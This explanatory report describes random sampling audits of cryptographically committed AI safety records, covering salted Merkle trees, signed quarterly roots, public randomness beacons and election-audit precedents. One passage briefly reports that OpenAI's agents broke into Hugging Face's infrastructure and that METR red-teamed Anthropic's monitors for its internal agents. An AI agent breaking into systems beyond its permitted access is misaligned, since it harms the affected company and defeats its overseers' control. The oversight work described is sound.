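# Random sampling audits of cryptographically committed AI safety records

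## What is committed, who audits it, and how one audit runs

A random sampling audit of committed safety records lets an outsider check whether an AI developer kept its own safety rules without reading all of its files. The developer publishes a short cryptographic value, the commitment, which fixes the contents of every record on a given date. A random draw then selects some of the records. The developer hands those over, and the auditor checks that each one matches the published value and that its contents comply with the rules. The developer cannot predict the draw, and cannot rewrite a record after publication without a visible mismatch, so it has to treat every record as one that might be inspected, even if only a modest number are disclosed. Cloud storage, election audits and financial audits already use parts of this procedure, but its use on AI safety records is so far only a proposal.

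### Safety frameworks and their records

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of them publish a safety framework, a document that names the capabilities the company regards as dangerous (such as help with biological weapons), the tests it will run for them, and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the parts that recur, including conditions for halting deployment or development, a schedule of evaluations, and internal and external oversight. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes Anthropic's current policy as organised around recurring risk reports, executive approval and external review.

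These are all promises about conduct, and the evidence of that conduct is in internal files. Five kinds of record matter most.

| Record | What it holds | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation run | Model version, test, date, score | Did the test happen when the framework required it? |
| Risk assessment | The conclusion staff drew from the scores | Does it cite runs that exist, and follow from them? |
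| Release approval | Who allowed which model into which use | Did the right person sign, and after the tests? |
| Exception | Who waived a rule, why, and until when | Did that person have the authority, and did the waiver end? |
| Incident report | What went wrong and how staff responded | Did staff escalate it within the time allowed? |

Approvals and assessments cover use inside the company as well as public release. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. During those weeks, an outsider could have learned how the company handled the model only from its internal files.

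An auditor can find a record in breach of a rule only if the rule is specific enough to be broken, and many are not. Stelling et al. (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks and found it hard to determine from them whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that adopted the best current practice on every point would score 51%, almost three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executive leadership. An auditor checking a release approval there would not know from public documents whose signature to look for. Cryptography cannot fix this, because the developer has to write down the rule before anyone can sample for breaches of it.

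Publishing the files would solve the problem of access, but developers have reasons to refuse, some of them good. The record of a biological-risk evaluation may contain dangerous answers, and other records describe unreleased products or weaknesses in the company's security. A less flattering reason, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), is the worry that outside assessors will uncover improprieties that create legal or reputational trouble.

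Outsiders have mostly gained access to AI companies by invitation. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. What the public learns also passes through the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the auditing institute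 AVERI, opens with the complaint that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. This would do more than any batch of files could, because assessors can talk to staff, watch live systems and follow up on anything odd. But an assessor who arrives in October sees July's files only as they exist in October. Logs are ordinary computer files, and Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* how easily someone can rewrite them to show events that never happened. A commitment published in July would let the assessor detect any later changes to the committed files. Sampling those files at random also lets a small team audit an archive too large to read in full, and prevents the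 host from influencing which files are chosen.

The auditor can be any outside body with an enforceable right to demand records and the skill to judge them. It could be an evaluation group such as METR, a government inspectorate, or a firm that the developer hires because the law requires an audit. Illinois will require such audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Internal auditors could run the same procedure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes them as staff with unrestricted access who report directly to the board. But their findings stay with the board unless it shares them.

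### Hashes, commitments and openings

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the most common one, always produces a 64-character string. The same file gives the same string on any machine, even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string. In an example from the documentation of falsify, a tool that hashes the pass criteria of AI tests, a 316-byte file with a pass threshold of 0.85 hashes to a string that begins 9cb2a71b. Changing only the threshold, to 0.80, gives a string that begins 77559d46.

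A commitment is a short published value that fixes data without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope, which nobody can read from outside or swap. A hash alone fixes a record but doesn't hide one whose contents are easy to guess. If a record can only read "approved" or "refused", an outsider can hash both versions and see which one matches. Hashing each record together with a salt, a secret random number, makes such guessing impractical. The developer can then combine the hashes of thousands of records in a Merkle tree and publish only the single hash at the top, which covers the whole committed set. Auditors call this set the population.

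The developer opens a record by disclosing it with its salt and a short proof that it belongs to the committed set. The auditor recomputes the hash and checks it against the published commitment. The check fails if the developer changed anything in the record after publication, even a date. If the developer has lost the record or refuses to produce it, Kroll and colleagues observe that everyone can see that the committing party misbehaved, but not how, because the committed document may be embarrassing or a sensible one may never have existed.

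For this reason the audit treats both failures alike. A record is bad if it would fail when drawn, either because the developer cannot open it or because its contents break the rule under examination. Whether a record is bad depends on the developer's compliance, not on how dangerous the model is. If a model gives competent instructions for a nerve agent during a test, the record of that test is good, provided the developer ran the test on time, recorded the result and applied the safeguards its framework requires. A reassuring report on a harmless model is a bad record if the tests ran a week after release. A careful forgery written before the commitment is harder to detect because it opens just as a true record does, and the auditor can expose it only by checking its contents against other evidence.

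### One audit in five steps

An imaginary developer has 5,000 records in its safety files for one quarter. Of these, 100 are release approvals, and the other 4,900 are evaluation runs, risk assessments, exceptions and incident reports. The auditor has time to open 200 records. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

1. Commit. When the quarter closes, the developer freezes the 5,000 records, computes the commitment and publishes it, with the number of records, in a place it cannot edit later. (Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register, the official gazette of the US government.) Each record now has a fixed number from 1 to 5,000 and fixed contents.

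2. Wait. For an agreed period, say three days, nothing happens. Then a public source issues a random value that nobody could have predicted when the developer published its commitment. The order matters more than anything else in the procedure. If the developer knew the 200 numbers before it committed, it could tidy up those 200 records and leave the other 4,800 as they were. Nor should the auditor pick the value, since the developer could then suspect a hunt for trade secrets, and the public could suspect a favour.

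3. Draw. Both sides feed the random value into a program that they agreed on beforehand, and it returns 200 different numbers between 1 and 5,000. Anyone else with the value and the program gets the same list. In a plain draw each record has a 4% chance of selection. That means about four release approvals in an average sample, which is thin, given that approvals are where a broken rule can do the most harm.

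4. Open. By a deadline, the developer hands over the 200 records with their salts and proofs, and the auditor recomputes the hashes. Any record that the developer fails to produce counts as bad. The contents go to the auditor under a duty of confidence, and the remaining 4,800 records stay closed.

5. Judge. The auditor reads each opened record against the framework and, where the record alone proves little, asks for supporting material such as the raw output of a test. The result is a count. It might be two bad records among the 200: an approval signed four days before the evaluation it cites, and an incident report that nobody can find.

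If an audit opens 200 of 5,000 records and finds two bad ones, auditors can use sampling theory to estimate how many of the other 4,800 are bad. The consequences for the developer depend on contract and law.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Each step is older than frontier AI. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) reports computer scientist Ed Felten's example of how officials could prove that a random procedure had really been random. In the morning, before an airport checkpoint opens, the security agency picks a random value and commits to it. At the end of the day, the public can open the commitment and verify that the agency selected passengers by a fair random method rather than stopping people whose looks it disliked.

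Felten also co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms*, with Kroll and five others. *Accountable Algorithms* develops the idea into a general scheme for overseeing automated decisions. Its goal is procedural regularity, meaning that the same rule, fixed in advance, applies to everyone. An agency publishes commitments to its decision rule, to the data about each person and to each outcome. It then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data have some property without revealing the data, to demonstrate that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed outcome. Where the decision involves chance, as in the US lottery for immigrant visas, the random value has to come from outside the agency's control. Otherwise the agency could rerun the lottery until it liked the winners.

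A sampling audit uses the same parts differently. In the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the decision itself uses randomness, and a court or oversight body demands an opening when somebody contests an outcome. In a sampling audit, randomness determines which files the auditor sees, and no complaint is needed. This suits AI safety records because a skipped evaluation usually has no victim who knows about it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which also builds on this work, applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to government access to encrypted data. It describes record-keeping that prevents back-dating and that the public can audit while both the records and the rules stay secret.

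Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, informally raised the suggestion for AI developers in 2026, in a LessWrong thread that begins *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*. He was concerned about what a company can prove after an incident. If it produced a log of what an AI agent received and did (its trajectory), critics might say the log was doctored. The log would carry more weight if the company had published hashes of its trajectories in close to real time. Adler thought the company might still be accused of "patiently seeding a false trajectory", and that it would help to announce the logging system in advance and have a third party verify it.

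Adler added that he was not proposing the measure as such, partly because the hashes might give away information. A commenter replied that publishing one commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened, would hide the volume of activity, and cited a ChatGPT transcript for the claim that the cryptography was feasible. Adler conceded that the signal could probably be obscured but still worried about unanticipated leaks. Nobody in the exchange had built or analysed such a system, so the idea is best read as a sketch. It also lacks a random draw, because the company decides which trajectory to reveal. A company with a clean log for one incident could reveal that log and keep quiet about ten others.

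### Adoption

As of October 2026, no frontier developer is known to have published commitments to its safety records, and no auditor is known to have drawn a random sample from records committed in this way. Some private arrangement may exist, but a commitment that only the auditor has seen would lose much of its value, because the public could not tell whether the developer and auditor had replaced it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits among the field's unsolved technical problems.

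Researchers have built some of the parts such an audit needs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes tamper-evident logs for AI agents and contrasts them with the integrity checks in Amazon's cloud logging service, which require users to trust Amazon as operator. That trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, as a developer under audit is. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a system that issues durable receipts for single policy decisions, and states that the underlying cryptography is not new. The system has no public service through which outsiders could monitor the log. According to MINT Research, a pilot at Google DeepMind protected the evaluator's secrets rather than the developer's, by keeping the evaluator's test prompts hidden from Google.

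The nearest working project is PRML, an open format that the Estonian firm Falsify OÜ maintains along with the falsify tool. Before a test, the tester writes a file that records the metric, the threshold the model must meet, a hash of the dataset and the random seed. The tool hashes this file, and a public registry can add a timestamp from an independent authority and an entry in a public log. Afterwards, anyone can check that the criterion in the final report matches the one on record. In the project's live example, an evaluation of the text watermark SynthID-Text, the testers fixed six pass thresholds before the main run. Of the 12 published outcomes, 8 met the thresholds and 4 missed them.

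PRML commits a developer only to its criteria, not to the rest of its safety file. It involves no sampling, and no auditor has a right to demand anything. The falsify documentation states that a receipt does not show that the reported score is true or that the run took place after the timestamp. A tester could run the test privately, set a threshold just below the score, and only then register the threshold. The format could still be useful in a sampling audit, because an auditor who opens an evaluation record could check its threshold against an earlier public timestamp.

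Uptake is low. Falsify's maintainers publicly predicted that the format would attract at least three outside contributors within 14 days, but it had attracted none by the deadline in May 2026. They also read the 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their thresholds, and could work out the rule separating good results from bad in only three of them.

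## Building the commitment: salted entries and Merkle trees

To commit to its records for the quarter, the imaginary developer has to reduce 5,000 files of different kinds to one 32-byte value and still be able to open any one of them later without showing the others. It writes every record in a fixed format, hashes each with its own salt, combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and signs and publishes that hash. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle had described this tree of hashes by 1980, and public logs of website certificates have long relied on it.

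### From file to leaf

A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, not its meaning. Two programs can save the same release approval with the fields in a different order, or with one extra space, and the two files will have unrelated hashes. This could cause an honest developer to fail an audit, or let a dishonest one blame a real mismatch on its software. The developer therefore has to choose one encoding and describe it before making the first commitment.

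Recent prototypes do this in slightly different ways. *MathLedger* (2026), which records machine-learning experiments, hashes JSON (a common text format) with the field names in alphabetical order and no spaces. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* uses a binary form with a fixed field order and includes the length of each field. Without the lengths, "model 1" followed by "12 March" would produce the same bytes as "model 11" followed by "2 March", and the two records would share a hash.

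*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol for auditing private datasets, such as AI test sets, by random sample. Its specification fixes every byte and includes worked examples, and a second, independently written program gave the same results. An auditor of safety records would be wise to write such a program too, rather than use the developer's. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) reports that its own evaluation code had counted each altered entry twice, which produced accuracies above 100%.

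Once the record is in its fixed format, the developer draws a random salt and hashes the two together. The resulting hash is a leaf, one of the entries at the bottom of the tree. The developer has to keep the salt as well as the record, because without the salt it cannot open the record, which then counts as bad. NoCherry's software derives all the salts from one secret, which makes them easy to store, but a developer that lost the secret would lose every salt.

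### A tree of four records

For example, a set of four records has leaves L1 to L4. The developer hashes L1 and L2 together to get A, and L3 and L4 together to get B. The developer then hashes A and B together to get the Merkle root. The root depends on every byte of all four records and on their order.

Now the random draw selects record 3. The developer hands over the record, its salt, and two sibling hashes, L4 and A, with a note of which side each one goes on. The auditor, who has the published root, does three calculations:

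1. Hash record 3 with its salt, which gives L3.
2. Hash L3 with L4, which gives B.
3. Hash A with B, which gives the root.

If the result equals the published root, record 3 is the third record of the committed set. L4 and A are its inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't have to trust whoever supplies them, since a wrong sibling gives a wrong root. The auditor also doesn't learn what the other three records contain.

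If the developer had changed one date in record 3, the first calculation would give a different L3, which would change B and then the root. Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, tested this kind of check on 1,000 stored files. They altered files 2,220 times, mostly by a single bit, and deleted files 830 times, and full checks found every case without a false alarm. They introduced these faults themselves, so the trials confirm that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how it would hold up against an adversary who attacks the software around it.

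The left and right positions of the sibling hashes fix the record's place in the set, so a developer asked for record 3 cannot substitute a clean record 1. Leaves and pairs need different prefixes before hashing, a practice that Tadi and colleagues take from Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs. Without the prefixes, a developer could join the hashes A and B and present the result as a record.

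The tree also needs a rule for an odd leaf, one left without a partner. Some programs pair it with a copy of itself, so three records produce the same root as those three with the last one repeated. The developer could then claim either number of records, which would change the range of the random draw. Tadi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by moving the odd hash up a level unchanged. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* keeps the copying but has the developer sign the number of records along with the root, and checks each proof against that number.

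### What 5,000 records cost

Pairing reduces 5,000 leaves to 2,500 hashes, then 1,250, then 625, and after 13 rounds one hash remains. An inclusion proof therefore contains 13 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 416 bytes, except for the last eight records, which need only seven hashes because their branch moves up unpaired in several rounds. The proofs for the sample of 200 records total about 83 kilobytes.

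The developer could skip the tree and publish all 5,000 leaves as a flat list of 160 kilobytes, and anyone could check an opened record by looking for its hash in the list. NoCherry works like this, but its commitments take about 67 bytes per item because the software stores the hashes as text along with other data. At that rate, 5,000 records take roughly 335 kilobytes and 100,000 take 6.7 megabytes. Karamuk and colleagues identify the size of the commitment as the bottleneck and leave a Merkle version to future work. Tadi and colleagues measured both designs at 10,000 files. The auditor had to keep and protect 312.5 kibibytes of hashes with a flat list, but with a tree read a 32-byte root and received a 495-byte proof for each file. Yağız and colleagues needed 1,006 bytes for a proof of the same depth because, like NoCherry, they stored the hashes as text.

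For one developer's quarter, the flat list is a reasonable choice and simpler to get right. A tree becomes worthwhile when space is limited or the set is large. A newspaper notice has room for one root but not for 5,000 hashes. In a local simulation of the Ethereum blockchain, Tadi and colleagues found that storing 1,000 hashes used 252 times as much gas (Ethereum's unit for metering computation and storage) as storing one root. A developer could publish a single hash of the whole list instead, but then anyone checking one record would need the entire list. Tree proofs hardly grow with the size of the set. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach, who needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

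Computing time is negligible either way. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. The code of Yağız and colleagues is much slower, at about 22 milliseconds per check, but an auditor using it would still verify 200 records in under five seconds. Most of the work is in collecting the files, putting them in the fixed format and reading the ones drawn. A tree does not reduce the work of a complete audit. Tadi and colleagues spent 94% of the time in a full check fetching the files.

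### What the commitment guarantees

The tree makes the commitment binding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a study of cryptographic certificates for AI models, defines a commitment as binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages.

The guarantee rests on collision resistance, the assumption that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose the developer could open position 3 to two different records, both leading to the published root. The two calculations would start from different inputs and end at the same value, so at some step two different inputs must have given the same hash. The developer would then have found a collision, which we assumed was infeasible.

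The hash function must be collision resistant because the developer writes the records itself. If collisions were easy to find, the developer could prepare two versions of an approval with the same hash before committing, then decide after an incident which one to produce. The best known general method for finding a SHA-256 collision needs about 2^128 attempts, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

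Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and the assumption rests on many people having looked for one without success. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers attack versions with fewer steps. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) describes an attack on the 20-step version that can construct an input for any chosen hash in 9 to 22 hours on one graphics processor. Attacks on up to 47 steps are theoretical and would take at least 2^240 operations. All these attacks search for an input that produces a given hash, which is a different task from finding a collision, and Wain states that the new ones do not threaten the full function.

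Hash functions do fail, however. Researchers have computed collisions for SHA-1, the former standard that preceded SHA-256. Finding collisions may also be getting faster. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents found a collision in a six-round version of Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard, solving a public challenge that had stood for 15 years. The paper prints both messages, so anyone can check the claim. Language model fees came to less than $1,000 for this and twelve other results, not counting the computing power for the attacks themselves. The result does not break SHA-3, which has 24 rounds. But safety records may matter for a decade or more, and a developer cannot assume that a hash function will stay secure that long.

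If somebody found a practical way to make SHA-256 collisions in 2036, the commitments made in 2026 would mostly still hold. A collision attack lets an attacker create two files with the same hash, but changing an old record requires finding a second file that matches a hash already published, which is much harder. Researchers can make SHA-1 collisions today, but they have no practical way to find a file that matches a given SHA-1 hash. An old commitment would be unsafe if the developer secretly had the attack in 2026 and prepared a pair of matching files then. New SHA-256 commitments made after 2036 could not be relied on.

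To renew the commitment, the developer builds a new tree over the old records with a stronger hash function while the old function is still secure, and publishes the new root beside the old one. The new tree has to be built from the records and salts themselves, because a tree built over the old leaves would still depend on the old function. A developer could also publish two roots from the beginning, one made with SHA-256 and one with SHA-3. This adds 32 bytes, and a forger would have to defeat both functions with the same pair of files.

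### What counts as one record

The cryptography works equally well for any unit, so the developer could commit to whole evaluation campaigns, single test runs, or individual transcripts of a model's answers. The meaning of "4% opened" depends on this choice. Suppose 4,000 of the developer's records are evaluation runs, grouped into 100 campaigns of 40 runs each, with 250 transcripts per run. Suppose also that staff ran all of one campaign a week after release, in breach of the framework.

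| Unit | Number in the set | 4% sample | Bad records | Bad records expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Run | 4,000 | 160 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Transcript | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 400 |

All three samples contain 40,000 transcripts. If the sampling unit is a campaign, the audit misses the breach 24 times out of 25. If it is a transcript, the auditor will almost certainly find the breach, but must open 40,000 records and will count the same failure 400 times.

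Small units also make rare and important records less likely to be selected. If the set held a million transcripts and the auditor could still open only 200 records, each record would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. The auditor would then see at least one of the developer's 100 release approvals in only about one audit in 50. A developer free to choose its units could exploit this by splitting harmless material into thousands of tiny records. NoCherry limits this by fixing the share of records to be opened rather than the number. Padding then gives the auditor more records to check, but every record keeps the same chance of selection. It is still better to define the unit in the rules before the first commitment.

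Existing systems mostly use fine units because their builders want evidence about an AI agent's individual actions. *MemMark* (2026), a scheme for tracing changes in an agent's long-term memory, makes one commitment per sampled decision and groups the commitments into a signed tree for each session. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* logs individual policy decisions, and its throughput drops to about 242 records a second if every record must reach the disk before the system replies. At that rate, a million transcripts would take a little over an hour, so even this slowdown is tolerable.

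For safety frameworks, a single run seems the best default unit, since the rules mostly concern properties of a run, such as its date, the model tested and the pass mark. The developer can still commit to individual transcripts by building a small tree over the run's 250 transcripts and putting its root in the run's record. If the run is drawn for audit, a second draw can pick a few transcripts, each with a proof of eight hashes. The auditor reads only those few but knows that the developer can't change the others without detection.

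### Which fields go inside the hash

The commitment protects only what the developer hashed. If a test's pass mark is in a separate, unhashed document, the developer can edit the pass mark without changing the root. Each record should therefore contain everything an auditor needs to judge it, or a hash of that material.

| Field | What a later change could do if the field were left out |
|---|---|
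| Date and time | Move a late test to before the release |
| Model version | Pass off the results of a safer model as those of the released one |
| Threshold | Turn a failure into a pass |
| Result | The same, more crudely |
| Approver | Put an authorised name in place of an unauthorised one |
| Links to earlier records | Let an approval cite tests that nobody had run when it was signed |

A product name doesn't identify the model version precisely enough, because companies update models without renaming them. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would identify which model staff tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a commitment to the model for a similar reason, to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and deploying another. An approval should also contain a hash of the framework text under which someone gave it. Racioppi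 (2026), in *Mandato*, applies the same idea to a log of AI agents' actions, in which every entry refers to the exact version of the authorisation that applied and gives the outcome of each condition checked, though *Mandato* is so far a design without measurements.

Links help the auditor find related records and also show the order in which they were written. Nobody can compute the hash of a file before the file exists, so an approval that contains the hash of a test record must come later. An auditor who draws the approval can ask for the test records it cites and be sure they came first. Links don't prove the dates, because staff could write both records the night before the commitment and put false dates in each. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* acknowledges that its prototype takes the timestamps and the names of models and users on trust.

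The format should also specify how to treat an empty field. The checking program in *MathLedger* rejects an evidence file that lacks a required field, and an auditor can count an incomplete record as bad. Staff also need a way to correct a record after the quarter closes. Racioppi allows corrections only as additions to the history. A safety team that discovers a wrong score would add a new record in the next quarter that links to the old one, so the auditor could read both.

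### Signing and chaining the quarterly roots

A root alone is 64 characters that anyone could have typed, so the developer publishes it in a signed statement. The statement in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* contains the root, the number of records, the first and last record numbers and times, the policy that applied and the hash of the previous statement. The signature prevents the developer from disowning the statement later. The auditor has to get the key for checking signatures from an independent source, because a forger could sign a false statement and enclose a matching key.

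Each quarterly statement includes the hash of the previous one, which links the quarters together. Suppose the developer wants to alter a first-quarter approval after publishing its fourth statement. The alteration would change the first root and so the first statement, whose hash would no longer match the one in the second statement. To hide the change, the developer would have to replace all four statements, which are already public. An auditor who has kept only the newest statement can therefore check every earlier one against it. If record numbers also continue from one quarter to the next, so that the second quarter starts at 5,001, a missing block of records leaves a gap in the numbering, but records that were never numbered leave none.

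The developer might also keep two chains, both correctly signed, and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* says that its prototype cannot prevent this, and that readers must compare statements or rely on an outside witness. Publishing the statements in one place where everyone looks serves the same purpose.

Certificate Transparency logs instead use a single tree that only grows. Each new root comes with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that lets anyone confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. After five years at 5,000 records a quarter, such a tree would hold 100,000 records, and an inclusion proof would take 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Separate quarterly trees suit a sampling audit slightly better because each sample is then drawn from a clearly defined set of records.

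Chaining protects a record only after the developer publishes the first root that covers it. With quarterly roots, a test recorded in the first week of January stays editable until the end of March, so the developer could alter it after an incident in February. Racioppi acknowledges the same weakness in *Mandato*, where an operator can suppress entries before the next checkpoint, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signatory. Since a tree takes a fraction of a second to build, the developer could publish a root every day and let the auditor draw from all the quarter's roots together. Outsiders would then see how many records the developer's staff write each day, unless the developer pads the daily sets to a constant size.

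## Choosing the sample so that neither side can influence it

After the developer publishes its root, 200 of the 5,000 records are chosen for the auditor to open. Those 200 can stand in for the other 4,800 only if nobody with an interest in the result influenced the choice, so the random numbers that select them have to come from a source that neither side controls.

### Commit first, then draw

If a developer knew the 200 record numbers before committing, it could alter those records first, and they would all still match the root.

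Audits of AI models are also unreliable if the company sees the test data before committing to its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes attacks in which such a company can train a model that scores over 99% on those data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Drawing the test data after the company commits fixes this.

Some election officials have written this order into regulation. In a risk-limiting audit, they check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties whose machines can export a record of each ballot must upload two hashed files by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. One lists where every batch of ballots is stored, and the other holds the machine's reading of each ballot.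 Officials generate the random number that selects the ballots at a public meeting on the thirteenth day. A county clerk who wanted to alter the machine's file to match the paper would have to do so without knowing which ballots would be selected. The Secretary of State publishes the hash values and a video of the meeting.

The three-day wait in our imaginary audit works the same way, and it gives everyone time to notice a missing or garbled root before the draw. A longer wait wouldn't weaken the audit, since the developer can no longer change the records.

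### Four sources of random numbers

| Source | Developer's influence | Auditor's influence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own numbers | Repeats the draw until the sample is clean | None | Nothing |
| Auditor's own numbers | None, unless the auditor leaks them early | Can choose any records | Nothing |
| A value computed from the root | Searches for a favourable root before publishing | None | The calculation, but not the search behind it |
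| Public beacon or dice | Only by redrawing | None | The whole draw |

If the developer draws its own sample, even an honest developer cannot prove that it drew only once.

An auditor's private draw is better. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) propose one in *TRUCE* for secret benchmarks, the test sets that their owners hide so that AI models cannot train on them. The owner commits to each test item separately. The auditor then picks item numbers at random and sends them to the owner, who opens those items. If the auditor checks 100 items and all are good, Rajore and colleagues conclude that at least 95% of the benchmark is good, except with probability 0.006. This is because, if 5% of the items were bad, each pick would be good with probability 0.95, and all 100 would be good with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

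That conclusion holds only if the auditor drew at random, and Karamuk and colleagues object that third parties cannot re-check a selection made with the auditor's own randomness. An auditor who wanted to be hired next year could tell the developer the 200 numbers before the developer commits to the records, and the opened records would look the same as after an honest draw. An honest auditor also could not disprove a suspicion that they chose records to find trade secrets.

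Each side could commit to a secret number, then both could reveal their numbers and use the sum to determine the sample. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other is honest, but whoever reveals second can see the outcome first and refuse to continue. The public also cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on both numbers beforehand.

### Why the root cannot supply its own random numbers

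Computing the sample from the root itself would remove the need for an outside source. Both sides would feed the root into the agreed program and get 200 numbers without waiting. Cryptographers often use this method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which someone proving a claim hashes their own commitment to get the question a checker would otherwise have asked. It is safe when a cheat's chance of getting an easy question is something like 1 in 2^128, but in a sampling audit that chance is much larger.

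Suppose 250 of the developer's 5,000 records are bad. The first record drawn is good with probability 4,750/5,000. If it is good, the second is good with probability 4,749/4,999, and so on. Multiplying the 200 fractions, one for each record in the sample, gives a developer with only one try about a 3 in 100,000 chance of a clean sample.

A developer that can compute the sample before publishing the root can keep trying until it gets a sample it likes. Changing the salt of one record changes that leaf and therefore the root, and the new root gives a new sample. The developer knows which records are bad, so it can check whether the sample misses them all and, if not, try another salt. This takes about 35,000 tries on average, and each try takes at most a few hundred hashes, so a laptop would finish in seconds. The developer then publishes the root that worked, and the auditor recomputes the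 sample correctly and opens 200 good records. The search leaves no trace because salts are supposed to be random numbers, and the last one looks like any other.

A larger sample would not fix this method. If 250 of the 5,000 records were bad, the auditor would have to open about 1,460 to bring the chance of a clean sample down to 1 in 2^128. If only 25 were bad, it would have to open more than 4,800, nearly all of them.

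The two sides could instead slow the search down by agreeing on a function that takes an hour to turn a root into a sample. The developer would then need about 35,000 machine-hours, but it could run the tries in parallel, and companies that train frontier models have plenty of machines. A simpler solution is to use a random value generated after the developer commits.

### Beacons and dice

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues fresh random values on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a beacon of this design issues a 512-bit value about once a minute, mixing the output of at least two random number generators. The operator signs, numbers and timestamps each value and links it to earlier ones by hashes. Anyone can look up old values.

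NIST also describes how to use the values. The organiser first publishes a statement of exactly what it will do with the value from a stated future time. At that time, everybody hashes the statement together with the value to get the seed, the starting number for the program that draws the sample. For a safety audit, the statement would contain the root, the number of records, the sample size, the drawing program and the time of the draw. A developer that later changed the sample size would get a different seed.

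A beacon with a single operator requires some trust in that operator, since an employee could, for example, leak a value to the developer before publication. NIST suggests that the published statement could also commit to a secret number, which goes into the seed after the beacon has issued its value. The beacon's staff then cannot predict the sample. In a safety audit, the auditor should hold this secret, because the most likely conspiracy is between the developer and someone at the beacon.

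The drand beacon has no single operator. It is run by the League of Entropy, a group of organisations that, according to Verdict, set out to produce unpredictable random data that anyone can verify. Each operator holds a share of a signing key. In every round the operators sign with their shares, and once enough have signed, the partial signatures combine into one signature, whose hash is the random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so if enough operators colluded, they could learn the value early but couldn't choose it. The network that Karamuk and colleagues use issues a value every three seconds.

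Some public sources of randomness are also easier to influence than others. Karamuk and colleagues reject the random values produced by the Ethereum blockchain because the participants who add the last blocks in a period can influence them.

Election officials often use dice to choose audit samples. In Colorado, randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die for each digit of a seed at least 20 digits long. The state requires a week's notice of the meeting. Its 2025 audit used 20 separate dice (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). In November 2026, ten state employees in Pennsylvania rolled dice on a livestream to choose which batches of ballots the counties would count by hand (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Texas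 also livestreamed the selection for its first such audit that month, of a US Senate race (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

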